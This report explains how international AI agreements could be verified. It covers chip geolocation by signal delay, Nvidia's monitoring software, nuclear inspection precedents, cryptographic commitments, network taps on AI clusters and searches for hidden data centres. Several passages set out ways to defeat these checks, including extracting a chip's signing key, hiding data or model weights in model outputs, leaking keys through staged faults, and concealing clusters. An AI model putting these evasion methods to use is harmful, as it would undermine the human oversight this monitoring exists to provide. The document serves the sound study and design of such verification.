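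Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The 1,000 km limit holds only if the signal travelled through fibre, since a radio link is faster.

Busy networks, indirect cables and the chip's own processing time all add delay. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius at fibre speed. An owner can therefore make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method is good for confirming that a chip is somewhere it is allowed to be, but poor for finding a missing one.

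Suppose an exporter has permission to send chips to Johor in Malaysia, and the landmark is in nearby Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, and 26 through fibre. A reply in 5 milliseconds would rule Shenzhen out. Distinguishing Hanoi from Nanning, a Chinese city about 330 km away, is much harder. A landmark in Hanoi would need a reply in about 2 milliseconds to exclude Nanning at the speed of light, and an ordinary network delay could push a reply from Hanoi itself past that limit.

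With several landmarks, the chip has to be where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies two technical problems: converting a delay into a distance, and combining several uncertain distances into one position. It also considers sending the signals by satellite, but owners would probably have to install antennas, and somebody would have to pay for the service.

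*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that developers have built a rudimentary prototype of this for the H100. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a separate experiment that measured round-trip times to a rented cloud machine whose true site was known. The delays were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the 11 false locations tested around the world.

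The method failed to rule out two wrong answers out of 11, so it works only as a coarse filter. That may be enough for export controls, where the question is often whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but an inspector could not use it to find the building. The landmarks also need checking. In the experiment, one of the 169 probes that responded reported a delay that was physically impossible for its registered position, presumably because the position was wrong.

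The secret key is a more serious weakness. If someone extracts it from the chip, another computer near the landmark can sign the replies while the chip runs somewhere else. MIRI warns that current chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the full report by MIRI's Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates location by signal delay as highly feasible within two to four years, though with relatively low precision. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the H100's protection against reinstalling older, less secure firmware is good enough, and if it isn't, a treaty between rival states might need new chips. Today's hardware may be adequate against a smuggler with less money and expertise than a state.

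### Nvidia's software and the objections

Nvidia at first opposed building controls into its chips. In August 2025 it argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which hackers could exploit, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). However, a location check does not need a kill switch, because a chip can sign a message without giving anyone the power to turn it off.

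In December 2025 Nvidia introduced monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that can do part of an inspector's job. According to Nvidia, the customer installs the program on each server, where it reports the chips' condition and keeps an inventory of them. Once a day it collects signed evidence of each chip's identity and firmware, which an Nvidia service compares with the expected values. The service can authenticate the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not Hopper chips such as the H100. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia also developed a way to estimate location from network delays. The software cannot disable a chip.

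Participation was voluntary at first, so Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software would do little against smuggling. On 30 November 2026, under pressure from Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It also said it would continue visiting customers' sites after delivery.

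The requirement targets the right companies, since most known smuggling passed through intermediaries rather than the largest cloud providers. But Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. Nvidia had shipped at least 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025, so coverage was below 1.5%.

A chip that stops reporting may have failed, lost its connection or been moved to another country. If 1% of a 100,000-chip fleet is not reporting on an ordinary day, that is 1,000 chips, twice the loss of 500 in the sampling example. Inspectors would have to decide how long a chip may go without reporting before they visit. The software would help them choose where to go, but they would still need to check in person.

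Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale, that owners could send the signals through other computers, and that honest companies would bear most of the cost. The rerouting objection is weak against a test that times a chip's reply, because a detour makes the reply later. Hoefer's argument that location means little without context is stronger, since a chip takes just as long to reply whoever is renting it.

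Commercial objections have more to do with trust. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998, and foreign manufacturers began selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same result for chips. Chinese officials have shown that tracking can put a buyer off. In July 2025 their internet regulator questioned Nvidia about whether its H20 chips contained tracking or shutdown features, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Buyers elsewhere now have few alternatives to American chips, but they would have more if Huawei made enough to export in large numbers.

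Townhall also quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, which called the proposed security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A basic location check has now been tested, but nobody has yet shown that one works across millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would make some form of tracking compulsory. According to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, the bill as introduced gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at the time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. It would also require chip makers to report credible information about diversion and require the department to study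 further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

By November the Senate had put the Chip Security Act into its version of the annual defence act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chair whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final package. Eastland points out in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. The bill was therefore likely to become law, but had not by 5 December.

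Eastland describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. The choice matters because a location check tests a chip's position from outside, while an inventory system could be little more than the owner's list in electronic form. If the bill passes, the Commerce Department will have to decide in its rules whether chips must authenticate themselves, who receives the data, and what happens when a chip stops reporting.

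### How many inspections are enough

Before using the sampling formula, someone has to choose D, the loss worth detecting, and β, the acceptable chance of missing it, and neither choice is statistical. A company that would gain $50 million from diverting chips and lose $1 billion if caught has reason to stop once the detection probability exceeds about 5%. A government that wants a secret cluster for its armed forces might go ahead at 50%.

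Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests but disagreed about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Seismometers of the time often could not tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. In 1960 the United States asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. By early 1963 it had come down to seven, while the Soviet Union offered two or three.

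Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. Their chance of visiting the site of at least one secret test would have been:

| Inspections a year | If one tremor was a test | If ten were tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

In practice, inspectors would have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they might also have reached the right area and found no proof. The table does not show that seven inspections would have been enough or that three would have been too few. Better seismology justified some of the American reduction. The rest came from bargaining between Kennedy, who needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and Khrushchev, who regarded inspectors as spies. Khrushchev also believed that American negotiators had hinted they would accept about three inspections,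 but Kennedy denied that they had.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never agreed on an annual quota of on-site inspections. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests from outside its territory, and left underground tests legal. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, sets no annual quota. It lets any member that suspects a test request an inspection, which goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council vote for it.

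## Verifying an inventory that stays confidential

Khrushchev had some reason to suspect inspectors, because someone counting weapons may also learn how they work and where to target them. Researchers have since looked for ways to let an inspector confirm one fact about a stockpile without learning the rest. Some now hope to use the same methods in data centres.

### Managed access and information barriers

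Under managed access, inspectors enter a sensitive site but see only what the host has agreed to show them. Guides keep them to an agreed route, and staff cover anything secret before they arrive. New START inspectors, for example, counted warheads that were under covers. Britain and Norway tried managed access on a harder problem, monitoring the dismantling of one notional warhead. The UK government describes a visit in December 2008 to negotiate access and another in June 2009 for the monitoring itself. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) notes that inspectors, too, have a duty to avoid learning secrets that could help nuclear weapons spread.

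A shroud that hides a warhead would also hide a fake. A radiation detector could tell them apart, but its readings would reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier therefore processes the readings and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail, for example with a green or red light.

The two sides first have to agree on what a warhead must show to pass inspection. One option is to check a short list of attributes. In the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on a test that would confirm only the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass and a suitable mix of isotopes. Glaser, Barak and Goldston warn in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such thresholds tell a cheat exactly what will go unnoticed. If a warhead contains 4 kg of plutonium and the agreed minimum is 2 kg, its owner can remove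 nearly half and still pass. The other option is to compare each warhead with a template, a detailed radiation fingerprint of a warhead that inspectors already accept as genuine. A template is much harder to fool, but it contains the information the owner wants to hide.

According to *Measurement for Warhead Authentication* (2017), a host that builds the measuring device could include a way to fake the result, while an inspector that builds it could include a way to reach the secret readings. Designing it together doesn't solve this, because the device will probably stay with the host between visits. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, Cankaya notes that three decades of research have produced no electronics for this purpose that both sides trust, apart from extremely simple chips. Researchers have shown that a saboteur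 can alter a chip's behaviour by changing how the factory treats the silicon, without adding or moving any component.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags of 30 marbles each and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number without revealing that number. She secretly prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If those buckets held 412 marbles each, Bob now counts 442 in both. He knows the bags match, but he can't work out the 30 because he never learned the 412. If Alice had rigged one pair, Bob would have had a 90% chance of finding it.

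In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston replace the marbles with neutrons. An inspection compares a presented item with a trusted reference:

1. Both sides agree on the count that each detector would record if nothing stood in the neutron beam, say 5,000.
2. The owner, working alone, measures a genuine warhead. Suppose 1,200 counts get through at one position. The owner preloads the detector for that position with the other 3,800.
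3. The owner brings the reference, the item to be checked and two sets of preloaded detectors. The inspector decides which set goes with which item.
4. The beam passes through each item, and the detectors add the new counts to the preload.
5. The inspector reads the totals. If the items match, every detector shows about 5,000, as if nothing had been there.

The counts vary by chance, typically by about 71 (the square root of 5,000). An empty beam would produce the same variation, so the variation reveals nothing either. If someone had removed material and 1,500 counts got through, the total would be 5,300, which is too high to attribute to chance.

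An owner could try to pass off a fake by preparing a preload to match it. In each round, the inspector's choice in step 3 has a 50% chance of pairing the fake with the wrong detectors, so the chance of catching the owner within five rounds is about 97%.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood. Their detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they have no electronics to tamper with. Identical arrangements gave counts scattered around the agreed total, as expected. The test clearly exposed a mirror image, an arrangement with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth fake, with aluminium in place of one steel cube, was harder to detect, because a genuine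 item would give readings that unusual about 1.3% of the time. A rule that rejects the most unusual 5% of results would catch it, but a 1% rule would not.

Later work has addressed other weaknesses. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes an experiment with slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies, so the test can also detect when one isotope has been swapped for another. The host puts a secret filter in the beam, so the inspector can infer only the combined contents of the filter and the object. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, the inspector makes the detectors and records how each one scatters laser light, so a substitute is easy to spot. The host can destroy a few detectors at random to check that they contain nothing illicit. None of this work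 has involved a real warhead.

It also does not establish that the first reference item is a real warhead. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out that all the items a state presents could match one another and still be equivalent to an empty container. They saw no way to avoid starting with a warhead that inspectors already trust. Glaser and colleagues suggest picking one from a deployed missile, which is sensible because a state that armed its missiles with fakes would weaken its own deterrent. But inspectors would need a reference for every warhead type and an unbroken record of where each reference had been.

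Marleau and colleagues also found that the method protects secrets only when the test succeeds. If the item is slightly misaligned, its edges show up in the counts. If the beam fails to switch on, the detectors display the whole preload, which is a negative image of the warhead. An honest owner therefore risks exposing the warhead's design through a technical fault.

### Committing to a secret list

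An owner can also protect the inventory itself with a hash function, a calculation that turns any record into a short code. The same record always gives the same code, and nobody can feasibly find a different record with the same code. The owner can therefore publish the code as a cryptographic commitment, which ties them to that record without revealing it.

Suppose a state has five warheads. It adds a secret random number to each record, calculates the codes and publishes only the last column. (These codes are invented, and real ones are usually 64 characters long.)

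| Entry | Secret record | Random number | Published code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warhead 101, northern base, on a missile | 58213 | c41e |
| 2 | Warhead 102, northern base, in storage | 90467 | 07ba |
| 3 | Warhead 103, southern base, on a missile | 31875 | e92d |
| 4 | Warhead 104, repair plant | 66040 | 5f38 |
| 5 | Warhead 105, southern base, in storage | 12799 | a6c1 |

An inspector picks entries 2 and 5 at random. The state reveals those two records and their random numbers, and the inspector recalculates the codes. If they are 07ba and a6c1, the state has shown the records it committed to, and the inspector can look for the warheads. The other three records remain secret, but the state can no longer change them. The random numbers, which would be far longer in practice, stop outsiders from discovering a record by calculating codes for every plausible warhead and location until one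 matches.

The commitment proves that the list has stayed the same, but a false record produces just as good a code as a true one. If warhead 104 doesn't exist, the inspector can find that out only by opening entry 4 and visiting the repair plant, and a random choice of two entries has a 40% chance of including that one. If the state has a sixth warhead and never listed it, the inspector can open all five entries, find all five warheads and still not know that the list is incomplete.

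Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose a partial remedy for North Korea's unwillingness to give the United States an inventory that could serve as a list of targets. They divide a map of the country into 151,200 points. North Korea would write an entry for every point, saying either what is there or that there is nothing, and convert each entry to a cryptographic code. It would then combine the codes in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until a single code committed it to every entry. If a satellite found a suspicious building, the United States would name the point and North Korea would open that entry. If North Korea had omitted the site, the entry would be false and an inspection could expose it, though the United States would still have to find the building first.

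Warheads also move, so a fixed list soon goes out of date. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a "passport" for each warhead in which every new entry contains the code of the previous one. With each entry, the owner sends a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeys the treaty's rules. The software exists, and its developers showed an early version to the US State Department in 2023. Producing a proof took about 37 minutes on the test computer, and checking it took less than a thirtieth of a second. At 10,000 updates a day, the owner would need about 260 such computers, which a nuclear-armed state could easily obtain.

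The system uses an American and a Russian hash function side by side because neither country trusts the other's. The owner can't rewrite a record as long as one of the two is sound. Secrecy depends on both, because either function could expose the record by leaking its input. The proofs also depend on the owner entering accurate data. Perry argues that states keep their internal warhead databases accurate because mistakes are dangerous, but a state could keep an accurate database and show its treaty partner a different one.

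### Chips and the work they do

A company could commit to a chip register in the same way, though this is still only an idea. Each entry would list one chip's serial number, location and status. An inspector would open a random sample of entries and visit those chips. As with an open register, the manufacturers' serial numbers would help expose any chips left out.

Inspectors could check what chips are doing by committing the operator to a record of the data entering and leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with network taps, which copy the traffic on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. The taps calculate codes for the traffic and send only these to the inspectors. The operator keeps the data and must produce any part the inspectors later request.

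Here too, each side distrusts the other's electronics, so the proposal uses optical splitters, which are fused glass fibres that duplicate a light signal without electronics. A splitter gives the operator an exact copy of everything the taps send. The operator can then recalculate the codes and confirm that nothing else is going out. Another device rewrites unused parts of each data packet and evens out the timing, since an operator could hide messages in either.

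The main remaining gap is that an operator could hide data in the AI model's answers. When an inspector reruns the model, tiny rounding differences can change its output, so the inspector has to tolerate small deviations, and these could carry the hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity at 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Recording the exact software settings and the number of requests processed together could make reruns identical and close most of this gap.

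The requested data would go to an auditing facility inside the operator's data centre. In Cankaya's design, the facility has at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the published codes, reruns the computation and tests it against the agreed rules. The facility releases only a minimal verdict, and only if all the clusters agree. The same records could also help test claims about training.

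Much of the hardware for taps is already on sale, and the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 such devices to record its trading network. But nobody has validated the complete gateway. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, whereas a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. In mid-2026 the engineering firm Amodo reported in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it was building a pilot with taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing was running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team was trying to defeat the equipment and publishing the results. The three-cluster auditing facility remains a design.

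### Do inspections give away too much?

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US side in the New START talks, writes in the foreword to *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) that any inspections carried out at Russian sites will also be carried out at American ones. Measures that reveal too much about US warheads are therefore unacceptable to the US government, however useful they would be in Russia.

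The objection is more serious the more an inspector could learn. Opening 600 entries in a register of 100,000 chips reveals 0.6% of the list and perhaps a few addresses, and satellites can already find most of the largest sites. North Korea has more to lose because each inspection would reveal another site, and the United States would keep what it had learned if talks collapsed halfway. Even so, a commitment that keeps the full list secret at the start of negotiations is much better for North Korea than handing over everything on the first day.

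The objection is strongest against the auditing facility, where the inspector's own computers would handle model weights and customers' data. Cankaya replies that the data never leave the building, that the operator sees every output, and that an inspector caught stealing would wreck the agreement. The last point is the weakest, because a government might think the weights of a leading model were worth losing the agreement. A rigged computer could also leak information by deliberately producing results that differ from the others'. One false fault a month, on a chosen day, would convey about five bits, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four years. Cankaya therefore proposes a limit on faults, and accepts that practically no leaks to the inspector can be tolerated.

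Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the inspector's computers, because the operator could prove that a computation was correct without showing anyone the data. In one test, proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100, which would normally run the pass in under a second. At that speed, 28 chips could prove about 3,000 randomly chosen passes a day, enough for a 95% chance of catching an operator who misreported one pass in a thousand. But leading models are far larger, and these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips.

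## Searching for undeclared sites

An inspector could use network taps and cryptographic proofs to learn a great deal about a declared data centre, but nothing about an undeclared one. Nuclear inspectors discovered in Iraq in 1991 how much they could miss by inspecting only declared sites.

### Iraq before 1991

In 1969 Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which nearly all states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. During the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its main research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They checked the declared reactor fuel, found it where it should be and correctly reported that none had been diverted. Meanwhile Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit and at sites they did not know about.

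Iraq's main enrichment method used large electromagnets to separate isotopes, as the United States had done in the Second World War. Most specialists considered it obsolete, so few were looking for it. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

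*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the standard nuclear safeguards agreement was designed to cover only declared sites. Experts cited by Baker say its negotiators tended to assume that national intelligence agencies would find any secret sites and report them. In Iraq, both the agencies and the inspectors missed much of the nuclear programme.

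### What the Additional Protocol added

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997. A state can adopt it on top of its existing safeguards agreement.

The Protocol requires a much wider declaration. Besides sites with nuclear material, a state has to list uranium mines, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, closed plants and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can then look for inconsistent entries. If a factory has made parts for 2,000 centrifuges and the country's only declared plant has 1,000, the other parts may have gone to an undeclared plant.

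Inspectors can visit the listed places at 24 hours' notice, or about two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also ask to visit any other location in the country, but there they have to start with environmental samples and may use other methods only if the samples leave the question open. A state that says it cannot provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the inspectors in another way, for example at a neighbouring location.

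To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes a cotton cloth over walls, floors or equipment. A laboratory then searches the cloth for microscopic uranium particles and measures their isotopes. In natural uranium, about 0.7% of the atoms are uranium-235. A particle with 60% uranium-235 shows that highly enriched uranium was once in the building or on something that people brought into it. An owner can remove the machinery before inspectors arrive, but removing every particle is much harder.

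The Protocol is optional, and evaluations under it take time. According to Baker, 132 states had both agreements in force in 2021. The IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared material or activities. For states without the Protocol, the agency draws no conclusion about undeclared sites.

### How Natanz, Fordow and Syria's reactor came to light

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Inspectors first visited in February 2003 and saw an enrichment plant designed for about 50,000 centrifuges. The rule Iran then followed did not require it to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could argue that it had not yet broken its agreement. The IAEA had been asking states since 1992 to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them, but Iran accepted this only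 after the disclosure.

Western intelligence agencies found the next plant, Fordow, which Iran was building inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, a few days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, 6% of the number planned for Natanz. That was far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb.

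Israel identified a reactor under construction in Syria and bombed it in September 2007. The United States published photographs from inside the building the following April, and inspectors reached the site in June. By then Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building, but the inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" an undeclared reactor.

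The IAEA has since used its wider powers in Iran. Other states told it about suspect locations, and at three of them it found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Iran kept inspectors out of two of these sites for about seven months, despite the 24-hour rule. The particles were still there after the delay, but an operator could empty a data centre in that time.

Tips like these appear irreplaceable. Baker finds no sign that the IAEA has its own process for finding undeclared sites that compares with its methods at declared ones. Intelligence agencies also need the IAEA, because its inspectors can turn a tip into evidence that other governments can assess for themselves. Those governments have little reason to accept a rival's secret evidence, particularly after the weapons that Iraq could not account for were never found.

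### Which systems caught violations

Baker reviewed how well each type of nuclear verification had worked up to the early 2020s.

| System | Known tests of the system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards without the Additional Protocol | Seven states sought nuclear weapons while in the NPT | Missed secret sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea; caught North Korea understating its plutonium |
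| IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol | Undeclared activities in Iran | Detected, with the help of tips |
| Inspections and data exchange under the INF Treaty, START and New START | One serious alleged violation, a Russian missile banned by the INF Treaty | The United States detected it and accused Russia 26 years after the treaty took effect |
| Global network of sensors for nuclear tests | Six North Korean tests | Detected all six |

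Baker correctly concludes that the strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, but the systems have had very different amounts of testing. The sensor network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. A network with only a 50% chance of detecting each test would have done so less than 2% of the time, so the real detection rate is almost certainly higher. North Korea also announced its tests, so the list of tests does not depend on what the sensors found. The Additional Protocol has been tested by a single known case. A system that catches only one violator in five would have the same perfect record 20% of the time, and a violator it missed might never appear in the record.

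No state is known to have tried to divert enough material for a weapon from a site under IAEA safeguards. This is a success for inspections of declared sites, but also a reason to expect cheating elsewhere.

### What an empty search is worth

Failing to find a hidden site is good evidence that none exists only if the search would probably have found one. Imagine 100 countries, ten of which have a hidden site. A search that finds such sites 80% of the time exposes eight of them. It comes up empty in the other 92 countries, and two of those do have a site, which is about 2%. A search that works 30% of the time exposes three and comes up empty in 97 countries, seven of which have a site, or about 7%. In general:

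remaining chance = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

Here p is the chance, estimated before the search, that a hidden site exists, and d is the chance that the search would find it if it did. Inspectors in Iraq saw only declared fuel, so d was close to zero, and a decade of clean reports should hardly have changed anyone's view of whether Iraq had a secret programme.

A second empty search helps only if it could find what the first one missed. After the 80% search, a different and equally good method would reduce the remaining chance from 2% to about 0.4%. Taking another satellite image of a building whose contents don't show from above would leave it at 2%.

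A government's suspicion before the search also matters. If it initially thinks there is a 50% chance of an undeclared site, it should still think there is a 17% chance after a search of the better kind finds nothing. Two governments with different initial suspicions can therefore accept the same search results and still disagree about whether to trust the other side.

### Evidence of a hidden data centre

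An emptied data centre leaves inspectors less evidence than an emptied enrichment plant. They may find cables, transformers and cooling equipment, but nothing that shows what the computers were doing in the way that uranium particles show past enrichment. Inspectors therefore have to find the site while the chips are there, or trace the chips on their way to it.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide the task into checking that owners have accounted for all large-scale use of known data centres and checking that nobody has a hidden cluster. They point out that a rational cheat will choose whichever violation is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect misuse of declared chips 95% of the time but a hidden cluster only 30% of the time, such a cheat faces about a 30% chance of detection, and better monitoring at declared sites would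 not raise it.

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods by how much access they need. Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence need little or no access to the suspected country. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers need its approval, and chip tracking depends on rules about hardware. The table sorts the main sources of evidence for a hidden site in the same way.

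| Evidence | Can it work without the suspect's consent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Yes, if the makers and sellers cooperate; no, if the suspect makes its own chips | Smuggling, and owners who misstate where their chips are |
| Satellite images | Yes | Small sites look ordinary |
| Aircraft and drones | Not lawfully over the suspect's territory | They show only the outside of a building |
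| Electricity records | Usually not, because a local utility holds them | Other users have similar demand, and a site can generate its own power |
| Interviews with staff | No | Staff may lie successfully |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, though the state can punish them | The site may need only a few loyal people |
| National intelligence | Yes | Other governments can't easily check it |

**Chip supply.** Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's ownership data to trace about 78% of the world's AI computing capacity to a named company. They expect further tracing to leave roughly a million H100e untraced, and treat this as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI corrected a double count as large as the expected remainder in April 2026. Ownership data also don't show where chips are, so a company could keep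 50,000 of its million correctly attributed chips at an undeclared site for its government.

**Power.** A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) draws about 10 megawatts day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size in 2023, few enough for analysts to examine one by one. There were 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines add to the candidates because their demand is just as steady, and the United States alone has at least 137. A state can also power a site without using the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much.

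**Images.** Cooling equipment can also reveal a hidden site. A 10,000 H100e facility fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a cooling tower would be unusual on a building that small, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. Koopmanschap and Barten's size limit comes from one automated classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four cases are too few to fix the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may do better. The analysis also assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with deliberate concealment, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out.

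Nobody has yet studied some unusual locations in much detail. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines how well heat, sound and images would reveal computers on the seabed. According to the paper, it is unclear whether building such sites at the scale of frontier training is feasible.

**People.** Baker and colleagues give more weight to people than to pictures. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence are three of their six main layers of verification, while satellite images are only a supplement. These methods also need less preparation than new security features or monitoring devices for chips. How well they would work is unclear, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person independently has the same chance of reporting the site in a given year, the chance that at least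 one does so is:

| People who know | If each has a 1% chance of reporting | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

A protected reporting channel and a promise of asylum might move a project from the right-hand column towards the left, while careful selection of staff would move it the other way. Staff do not decide independently whether to report, because one harsh punishment can silence everyone. Staff who stay silent out of loyalty would also conceal the project in interviews, so combining reporting and interviews helps less than one would expect from their separate success rates.

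**Intelligence.** Spies and intercepted messages exposed Fordow and the Syrian reactor, and they are the methods most likely to work against a determined state. But an agency may withhold its evidence to protect the source, and the accused state can call the evidence a fabrication. A treaty could let a member demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected undeclared site. The visit would test the accusation without exposing the source if inspectors arrived before the chips were moved.

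Inspectors would do much of the searching for undeclared sites at the start of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, only chips made earlier could be at hidden sites. Those chips would also age and fail, so a hidden cluster would become less valuable each year.

### How small a cluster can matter

The size of cluster worth searching for depends on what it could do. In training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 290 days is about 25 million seconds. The table shows how much training each cluster could complete in that time. It uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites of each size.

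| Cluster | Training in 290 days | Rule that uses this amount or size | What an analyst might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10²⁶ FLOP | California's threshold for frontier models | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 H100e | 10²⁵ FLOP | The EU's threshold for notifying the Commission | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100e | 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty bans larger training runs | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
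| 16 H100e | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty requires registration above this size | Nothing: two servers in a room |

MIRI's draft sets the registration threshold at 16 H100s, more than 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites can find reliably. The low threshold makes sense as a safety margin. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single cluster below the threshold would be of little use to a cheater. However, someone might combine many such clusters. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, but inspectors who found one small group could not easily prove that it belonged to a larger one.

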